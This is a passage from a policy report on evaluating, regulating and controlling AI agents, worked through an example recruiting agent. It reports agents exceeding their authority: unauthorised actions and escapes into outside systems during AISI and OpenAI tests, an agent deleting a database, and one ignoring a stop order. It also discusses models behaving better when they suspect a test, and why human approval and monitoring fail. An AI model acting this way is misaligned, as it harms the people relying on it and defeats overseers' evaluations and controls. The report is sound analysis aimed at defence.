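The figure of 100 failures is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. Whether the employer can accept the possibility of 100 depends on the type of failure. A hundred wrong interview times in 10,000 runs would be a nuisance, but even one deletion of the applicant database could be intolerable, and 30,000 runs without a failure would not rule that out. Removing the agent's permission to delete records would take far less work than running enough tests to show that it never will.

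A few test runs without a failure are weak evidence that a model is safe. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs, while five of the seven models took none. Those five had 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, so they cannot establish that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

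The formula also assumes that the scoring software detects every failure. If it misses one in five, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs rises to about 1.2%. The runs are also often not independent, because those that share leftover files or accounts can influence each other, as they did at AISI. The assessor should therefore vary the tasks and reset the whole environment between runs.

After a failure, the employer will usually change the agent and test it again. The employer should then restart the count of clean runs from zero, because the earlier ones came from a different version.

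### When a model suspects a test

The calculation is valid only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it would in real use. A model may detect signs of a test, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy mailbox or a password left conveniently unprotected. If those signs lead it to behave better, the runs without failures are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

Suppose the recruiting agent suspects a test in 240 of 300 clean runs and always behaves properly when it suspects one. Only the other 60 runs are evidence of how it acts when it believes the work is real. Sixty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%, or nearly 500 failures in 10,000 runs, compared with 100 if all 300 runs counted.

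In Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5.2 has one of the lowest rates of using outside resources, but Pogorelec's article also reports Anthropic's finding that it voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 could therefore come from the model recognising the test, and the failure rates alone do not show how much.

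Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. Anthropic's evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation before it entered real systems. AISI has found mixed evidence on whether its agents understood that their actions were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examines the Mythos 5 runs to assess the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match its developers' intentions.

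Defenders of testing can reply that suspicion weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a failure. AISI does not claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, but argues that it warrants attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". Anthropic uses Siren before release to find behaviour it should correct, which doesn't require knowing exactly how often that behaviour will occur in use. This reasoning supports testing as a way to find faults, but does little to justify a supplier presenting a clean test as proof of safety.

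Assessors can also check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, by sorting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test and comparing the failure rates of the two groups. Similar rates would be reassuring, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests also help. An employer has an advantage over a laboratory in building them, because it can recreate past vacancies with the applicants' details replaced.

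The remaining reply is that nobody should rely on tests alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on tests, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of the company's own use of its models. It acknowledges that awareness of being tested may be more common among models than the company believes. Monitoring real work removes the need to imitate it convincingly, but it detects failures only after they happen. That is acceptable for learning how often the recruiting agent books the wrong interview time, but not for learning whether it will delete the applicant database.

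## Meeting safety duties

If the recruiting agent deletes the applicant database, the employer has probably not broken any of the new laws on AI safety. Those laws mainly bind the developers of the most capable models and are meant to prevent much larger disasters. A company that deploys an ordinary agent has to look to older laws, sector rules, its contracts and voluntary standards.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

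The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the systems that companies build on them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risks are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies using the models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to meet this definition if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

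Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and attack

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the harms in question, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

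The Act does not define AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover them because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system once it has an interface. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. For the recruiting agent, the model's developer therefore has the Article 55 duties, while the supplier and the employer have the duties for AI systems, including, from December 2027, the high-risk rules for hiring.

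The Commission calls its view preliminary, and not everyone has accepted it. In November 2025, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). But the definition includes outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a command that deletes a database seems to fit.

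### What the code of practice adds

Article 55 gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary code of practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risks and reports to the EU's AI Office on each model. The developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Signatories have also promised to reassess the risks after a serious incident.

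The chapter requires each developer to decide who is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An employer has no such duty, but it could copy the arrangement for its recruiting agent. The head of recruitment could own the risk of a deleted database, and the IT department could monitor the agent. An internal auditor could check their work, and a board member could oversee all three.

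### The enquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and can use its formal powers if these are not enough.

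The Commission used the powers within weeks. It sent more than 30 developers requests for information about how they secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The office judged those documents insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

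Bloomberg's sources said the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

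Even a successful case might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that if the Commission restricts a model, the developer can say it has switched to a different one. He wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

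The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose model supports his reading, since it leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this as a structural gap in the Act.

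A Commission official told Euronews that the office will not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which explains why a regulator would want the power but doesn't show that the Act grants it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape would hardly qualify.

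The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This argument is persuasive for a model the developer later sells, but less so for one that never leaves the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face.

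Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act applies when a company puts a model to use internally, unless it developed and uses the model solely for scientific research, and that testing before internal use is outside the Act. On that reading, the Act's application could depend on whether OpenAI's staff had already been using the escaped model for other work. The Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, a possibility Bloomberg's sources mentioned. It would then not have to argue that an escape amounts to a release, but it would still have to show that the exclusion for research does not apply.

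The dispute does not affect the recruiting agent directly, because the employer has already put it to use.

### Three state laws

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
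| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and information about new models | A safety framework and information about deployed models |
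| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's act closely into line with California's, and Illinois also took California's approach.

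California's definition also requires that the harm arise because the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. California treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that stay inside a company. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. But California doesn't require an independent check of those assessments. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An audit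 will be more useful if the auditor can question the framework itself, because a developer could write undemanding rules and follow them perfectly.

### Which law reaches the deleted database

None of the three state laws covers the deletion of the applicant database. The employer has no duties under them because it did not train a frontier model. The developer of the underlying model may have duties, but the loss of a few thousand applications causes far less than $1 billion in damage and injures nobody. Even a much larger loss might not count in California if the agent had simply misread an instruction, because that error would not match any of the three kinds of conduct in the definition.

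Article 55 of the EU Act does not cover a single deletion either, though it might cover a flaw that many agents share. Suppose a faulty model update caused agents at 50,000 employers to delete records, costing each employer $25,000. The losses would total $1.25 billion, but a Californian regulator would have to argue that the 50,000 deletions were a single incident. The EU definition of systemic risk fits this case better because it covers harm that spreads through the companies using a model. A supplier that built its recruiting agent on the faulty model could also report the developer through a channel that the AI Office has set up for such companies.

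The GDPR is the law that most clearly covers the deletion. Article 32 requires an employer to protect personal data against accidental destruction and to be able to restore access promptly after an incident. If the employer let the agent delete the applications and kept no other copy, it would probably be in breach, even if no outsider saw the data. An employer that restored everything from a backup within an hour might well have complied, because Article 32 requires only security appropriate to the risk. The UK GDPR contains the same duty.

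The United States has no general federal equivalent, but record-keeping rules may apply. Federal regulations require most employers to keep job applications for at least a year, and California requires four. These rules exist to preserve evidence of discrimination, so they would cover the applications but not the agent's calendar or its messages to suppliers.

Some sectors have stricter rules. EU banks, for example, must maintain and test backups under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, whatever kind of software deletes the data. Most employers have to get similar protection by contract, which could require the supplier to keep separate copies, delay every permanent deletion by 48 hours and restore lost data within a fixed time. But an applicant whose file disappeared would usually have no right to enforce that contract.

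### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

The employer also needs technical guidance on how to restrict an agent. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on their security and identity. In its early documents, NIST mostly asked for advice. A request for information from January covered prompt injection and agents that cause harm when no attacker is involved. A concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre discussed how organisations could identify an agent, limit its authority and trace its actions.

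An agent that works through a recruiter's account may have every permission the recruiter has. If it had its own account, the employer could remove the agent's right to delete records without affecting the recruiter, and the log would show whether the agent or the recruiter had acted. Neither document gives employers a standard they could certify their agents against. Singapore's framework, also voluntary, contains more advice for organisations that deploy agents.

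The White House accord of September 2026 is another voluntary measure. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Companies that keep to the accord will have outside auditors well before Illinois requires annual audits, but the accord has no fines like those in the state laws for companies that break it.

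The employer would mainly benefit from better information about the model inside its agent. For example, the employer could ask the supplier whether an auditor had examined how the model behaves when it lacks permission to finish a task. But the audit would not cover the passwords and permissions the employer had given the agent.

### Catastrophic harm and everyday failures

Lawmakers have good reason to concentrate on rare catastrophes. A court can order compensation for a lost database, but no compensation would be adequate for thousands of deaths, and the company responsible might be unable to pay. The law therefore has to apply before the harm occurs. Only a few developers train the most capable models, so regulators can examine each one closely, and high thresholds spare small companies the cost of writing frameworks for risks they could hardly create.

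Critics can reply that catastrophes and everyday failures may have the same causes. For example, both the PocketOS deletion and the incidents in AISI's cybersecurity tests happened when agents exceeded their authority to finish a task. A regulator that hears only about incidents above the threshold will miss many smaller ones that could have warned of a larger one. This is a good reason to collect information about everyday failures, but it does not show that every deployer needs a licence or an annual audit.

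Another argument for regulating everyday failures is that they are common. Very few of the incidents this report describes from Wang and colleagues' collection would come near a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. For many such failures, the frontier laws do not require the developer to explain what went wrong. Customers who lose a service because another company's agent deleted something may have no contract that covers the loss.

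Defenders of the thresholds can argue that other laws already cover much of this, as the GDPR does for the applicant database, and that deployers can easily prevent many failures by withholding permissions. They can also argue that a new duty to report every wrong interview time would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. This argument is convincing for the applicant database, at least in the EU and UK. It is weaker if the agent deletes product designs or source code, because the GDPR protects only personal data. But an employer can protect its own designs with backups and a good contract, so the case for new rules is strongest for people outside the contract who depend on what the agent can delete.

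## Choosing controls and resolving conflicts between them

Backups and contracts help an employer after its agent has done damage. Other controls restrict what the agent can do or give someone a chance to stop it. Each control works well against some harms but barely works against others, so an employer has to combine several.

### What each control does

IMDA advises organisations to build least privilege into the software, so that the agent cannot call a forbidden tool, rather than rely on instructions. The tool then stays blocked even if a CV contains hidden instructions to use it. An agent can sometimes act on data without seeing it. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, runs a payroll agent but keeps salaries and bank details in a sealed system that the agent cannot read. A recruiting agent could similarly use a mail tool that looks up candidates' addresses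 without revealing them to the agent.

A fixed procedure sets the order of the agent's steps in advance. For example, the software could block a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, whatever plan the model produces. This prevents skipped approvals and unplanned searches. It also gives every candidate the same number of reminders, which removes one opportunity for unequal treatment. But if the procedure contains a biased rule, the agent will apply that rule to everyone.

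Agent identity means giving each agent its own account, with permissions that expire and a named person or department responsible for it. This prevents little harm by itself, but it lets the employer trace and cut off one agent without locking out the staff. Shared agents are harder to manage. If one agent works for ten recruiters and has the combined access of all ten, any of them could use it to read files that only a colleague should see. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

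A human approval control makes the agent pause before certain actions until a person agrees. IMDA suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. If no approver is available, the software should block the action by default.

Logging records what the agent did, and monitoring uses the record to raise alerts or pause the agent. Attempts at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls typically trigger alerts. An agent that ranks older applicants too low would trigger neither of these alerts, so the employer also has to compare outcomes between groups.

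In a gradual release, the employer starts with few users, tools and systems. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. A recruiting agent could start by ranking applicants for posts the employer has already filled, without being able to contact anyone.

Shutdown has to work even if the agent ignores an order to stop, as the one deleting a Gmail inbox did. The employer should be able to cancel the agent's credentials and hold its outgoing messages. It also needs a list of unfinished work, so recruiters can take over the interviews the agent was arranging.

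| Control | Privacy violations | Biased decisions | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Strong: the agent can't leak what it can't read | Almost no effect on ranking | Strong: the agent can't delete or send without access |
| Fixed procedures | Prevent unplanned searches | Give everyone the same steps, but may repeat a biased rule | Strong against skipped steps |
| Agent identity | Shows which agent opened a file | Very little effect | Lets the employer cut off one agent |
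| Human approval | Helps if the approver sees the text and the recipient | Weak: one decision rarely reveals a pattern | Useful for a few irreversible actions |
| Logging and monitoring | Reveal leaks, but store more personal data | Strong if the employer compares groups | Reveal faults and can stop slow ones |
| Gradual release | Exposes fewer people | Affects fewer people, but may give too few decisions to detect bias | Limits the damage |
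| Shutdown | Stops further leaks | Stops further decisions once someone notices | Too slow for a nine-second deletion |

Suppose the employer removes the agent's permissions to delete records, email strangers and search beyond professional networks. The agent can no longer destroy the applicant database, send CVs to an attacker or find an applicant on a patients' forum. But it still ranks the 200 applicants exactly as before, because ranking requires only the CVs, which it has to read anyway. If it ranked applicants over fifty too low before, it will still discriminate against them, however good the employer's security is.

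### Why people approve what they should refuse

Human approval has two well-known weaknesses. Reviewers tend to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before (automation bias), and they pay less attention when they have to answer too many requests (approval fatigue).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

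Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automated check the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Even so, the gap is very large. Adding a person after the automated check would also have achieved little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

People did better in a shorter test with plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions.

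Another group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But an employer that wants certain actions never to happen should probably block them itself rather than leave the choice to each recruiter.

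Reviewers may become less careful with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents approved 27.9% of it at first and 42.4% later, while their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code may explain part of this, but software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests.

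IMDA recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, to detect such habits. But response time can mislead. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the typical time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as approvals increased, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. The employer would learn more by measuring how long a recruiter keeps an application open. It could also use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a request that the recruiter should refuse, as long as approving it has no real effect.

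Some approval requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made the consequences clear. A recruiter can judge "Reject 190 applicants, 140 of whose applications nobody has opened" much more easily than "Update 190 records". A refusal needs to cover the aim as well as the method. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to email an applicant's former manager could try to reach him through LinkedIn.

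Careful human judgement can still reduce bias. On the Danish job portal studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. But participants in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues mostly followed biased recommendations. To get the benefit of human judgement, employers could have recruiters assess at least some applications before they see the agent's ranking.

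### Ten hours of approvals or two

Suppose the recruiting agent requests approval 1,200 times a day and a recruiter spends 30 seconds on each request. The reviews would take 10 hours, more than a normal working day. If the agent requests approval only for the 60 irreversible actions, and the recruiter spends two minutes on each, the reviews would take 2 hours. Two recruiters could split the work and review 30 requests each.

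The shorter plan is clearly better, but it leaves 1,140 actions a day without review. Some of them can do lasting harm:

- **Reading:** opening an old payroll file changes nothing in the system, so the software may class it as reversible, but nobody can undo the disclosure.
- **Ranking:** a recruiter can correct a ranking at any time before the rejections go out. By then she sees one rejection at a time, and each may look reasonable.
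- **Omissions:** if the agent never finds or invites a candidate, there is no action to approve.
- **Combinations:** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result. For example, the agent might copy applicants' details into a shared spreadsheet and, a week later, give an outside agency access to it.

The plan also depends on the software recognising which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS agent guessed wrongly that its deletion would affect only a test copy. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, and found that a rule against a category failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

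Reviewers can also check a random sample of the other 1,140 actions. Checking 60 of them for 30 seconds each adds half an hour a day. If 1% of those actions are faulty, one day's sample has about a 45% chance of including a faulty one (1 − 0.99^60), and five days' samples have about a 95% chance. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar with its IT requests. Its agent handles the easily reversed 60% alone, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's solution for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%.

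Two minutes is also too short for some decisions. A reviewer can check who will receive an email in that time, but a recruiter can hardly reread an application. If 40 of the 60 irreversible actions are rejections of applicants and each takes five minutes to review, the daily review time rises from 2 hours to 4. An employer that cannot spare the time should slow the agent down.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

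Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
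- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 also requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties but did not rewrite either article.

Neither article requires a person to approve every action, so a plan that reviews 60 actions closely and samples the rest could comply. But Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do without setting a standard for how often they must succeed. A recruiter who understands automation bias can still approve a biased shortlist, so the employer needs its own evidence that oversight works, such as the share of planted errors that recruiters catch.

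### Sensitive data for bias tests

An employer has to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether its agent rejects them at a higher rate. Disability status is special category data, as are ethnicity and religion. Age and sex are ordinary personal data, so the employer can use them to check how the agent treats women and applicants over fifty.

For special category data, the 2026 regulation added Article 4a to the AI Act. Previously, only suppliers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under the Act. Article 4a extends this exception to employers and other deployers, and to suppliers of other AI systems. An employer can rely on it only if the processing is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

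1. Other data, including invented or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the employer documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or can access it.
5. The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier.
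6. The employer's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The final text largely follows that advice. It also states that the exception for employers creates no duty to test, so Article 4a does not require them to check their agents for bias.

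The first condition favours starting with paired tests, because they use invented applicants. An employer can then argue that an outcome audit needs real data. The fourth condition may prevent the employer from giving that data to an outside auditor. Deleting the data also removes the records needed for a later comparison, but the employer can keep totals for groups large enough that nobody is identifiable.

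An employer can ask applicants about their ethnicity and health on a voluntary form, then store the answers where neither the hiring agent nor the recruiters can read them. An analyst links the answers to hiring outcomes through code numbers and reports only totals. This protects applicants better than letting the agent infer their ethnicity or health, but the totals may mislead if people from some groups are less willing to answer.

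### Logs that record people

Safety requires a complete log, but the recruiting agent's log would contain a copy of every CV it read, including the applicant's explanation of her cancer treatment. In their draft controls, Khoo and colleagues make logging all model inputs and outputs a fundamental requirement, but they also advise against giving agents personal data unless strictly required. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that recording an agent's interactions to keep it consistent creates surveillance risks.

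Staff are affected as well as applicants. If the employer measures how quickly recruiters approve requests and how often they override the agent, it is monitoring them.

Deciding how long to keep logs is also difficult, because IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of an agent's failures, but the GDPR does not let an employer keep personal data longer than necessary. The employer can reduce this conflict by splitting the log into two parts. The first part, which the employer keeps longer, records the time, agent, tool, applicant's code number, permission used and result. The second part holds the text that the agent read and wrote. The employer locks this part, opens it only for an investigation or audit, and deletes it sooner, perhaps after six months where no other law requires longer.

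If someone discovers a leak after eight months, the split log will show that the agent wrote to a manager about a particular applicant, but it may no longer show whether the message mentioned her illness. The employer should therefore suspend deletion as soon as it receives a complaint. The agent should have no access to either part of the log, because it could leak the contents or alter the evidence.

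### Removing personal details

Many employers remove names, photographs and dates of birth before anyone assesses an application. This protects privacy and prevents some direct discrimination, but the rest of the application can still indicate characteristics such as gender. *Invisible Filters* (2025) describes a hiring model that Amazon abandoned because it penalised CVs containing terms like "women's chess club", which would have stayed in the CV even with the applicant's name removed.

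If the employer also deletes the details from its own records, the unequal treatment continues, but the employer can no longer detect it by comparing how often the agent selects men and women. It is better to hide the details from the agent and keep them for the analyst who checks for bias.

Removing a detail can also hurt the person it was meant to protect. If the software deletes the applicant's reference to cancer treatment but leaves the gap in her employment, the agent may rank her lower because the gap is now unexplained. The employer should hide the gap as well, or stop the agent from using gaps unless the job justifies it. If she needs an adjustment at the interview, the scheduling agent can receive the adjustment without the reason for it.

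### Matching controls to capabilities

The Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo and colleagues developed for GovTech, gives employers a method for choosing controls. It starts from the agent's parts, the design of the whole system and the agent's capabilities, and links each to particular risks. The employer scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must adopt controls for any risk where both scores reach the employer's thresholds.

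The controls have three levels. For each risk that reaches the thresholds, the employer must adopt the fundamental controls and should adopt or adapt the standard ones. Controls at the third level are best practice for high-risk systems. The employer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a worked example, a research agent that only searches the web and writes reports has 10 risks above the thresholds, which lead to 17 controls. A coding agent that can run programs and change files has 25 relevant risks, partly because the company in that example sets a lower threshold.

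The recruiting agent can manage files and data, so it might delete the applicant database. The draft lists recoverable deletion as a fundamental control. Withholding permission to change data and requiring approval for destructive changes are standard controls. The agent can also send official communications, so it might promise a candidate something the employer never agreed to. Fixed templates and human approval for sensitive messages reduce that risk.

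The thresholds can exclude rare but disastrous risks. In the research example, a risk counts as relevant only if it scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. An employer using those thresholds might give the loss of its database 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood, and would then not have to adopt any control for it. Treating every risk with an impact of 5 as relevant would be safer.

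The framework also barely covers bias. It mentions biased decisions as a possible harm, but none of the 46 risks in the draft covers an agent that ranks one group of applicants unfairly. The employer would have to add that risk itself, with paired tests and outcome audits as controls. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so for now it is mainly useful as a systematic checklist.

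### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses among tools and decides which steps to take, but people decide which tools exist. At the top, the model writes and runs new code without limits set by people.

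Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow as people give up control. An inaccurate model can only produce a wrong answer at the lowest level of autonomy, but at higher levels it can choose the wrong tool and build further errors on the result. Risks to privacy, security and safety grow too, because an agent that writes its own code can do things its developers never anticipated. They accept that more autonomy can also bring benefits, such as more help for the user, but see no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents that people can always overrule. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking different warning systems against each other.

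Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could help scientists understand human intelligence, compensate for human error and, if they became generally intelligent, help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over even a generally intelligent system. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a system under human control could deliver all the same benefits.

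A more practical objection is that keeping a person in charge of each step may give a false sense of safety if people asked for approval refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that Anthropic's automated check is also a limit that people set and can change, so the experiment compares two ways of controlling an agent and does not support removing control. The 1980 case helps explain the low refusal rate. The people who caught that error had independent information, but a recruiter who reads only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

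Critics can also object that autonomy is only part of the risk. An agent that writes its own code in a sealed environment with invented data may be less dangerous than a closely supervised one that can delete a live database. The paper's definition of full autonomy is also unclear. Its introduction refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed environment, but on its scale, any model that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous. By that definition, companies already sell fully autonomous agents to programmers.

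The argument is more convincing as a reason to keep hard limits and a working way to stop an agent than as a reason to make people approve more individual steps. The recruiting agent does not need to write and run code, so the employer can withhold that capability.

### A control plan for the recruiting agent

The employer can divide the work between the agent and its staff as follows:

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What a person decides | Main check |
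|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search named professional networks with approved terms | The search terms and any new source | Compare the people found with the wider pool of qualified people |
| Screening | Compare applications with the published requirements | The shortlist and every rejection, with the application open | Paired tests and outcome audits |
| Messages | Send invitations and reminders from fixed templates | Job offers and anything outside the templates | Sample messages for leaks and unequal treatment |
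| Scheduling | Offer free times through a calendar tool that can't delete other appointments | Changes to existing appointments | Compare how many times each candidate received |
| References | Ask referees named by the applicant to confirm dates and job titles | Any other question or contact | Review all replies that contain health details |
| Records | Add notes and mark duplicates | Permanent deletion, after a 48-hour delay | Practise restoring the database |

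The agent has its own account and cannot access payroll files or the bias analyst's data, or change its permissions. Separate agents handle screening and scheduling, and the scheduling agent receives only contact details, free times and any adjustments. After a recruiter approves a batch of rejections, the system holds it for a day so that a colleague can stop it if it is faulty, before candidates see the rejections.

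The employer first tests the agent on past vacancies, then uses it for one type of post, and adds others only after checking the results. It combines the figures from similar posts so that its bias audits cover enough applicants. Two named recruiters can shut the agent down, and the team practises filling a vacancy without it. If the supplier changes the model, the employer repeats the tests and goes back to using the agent for one type of post.

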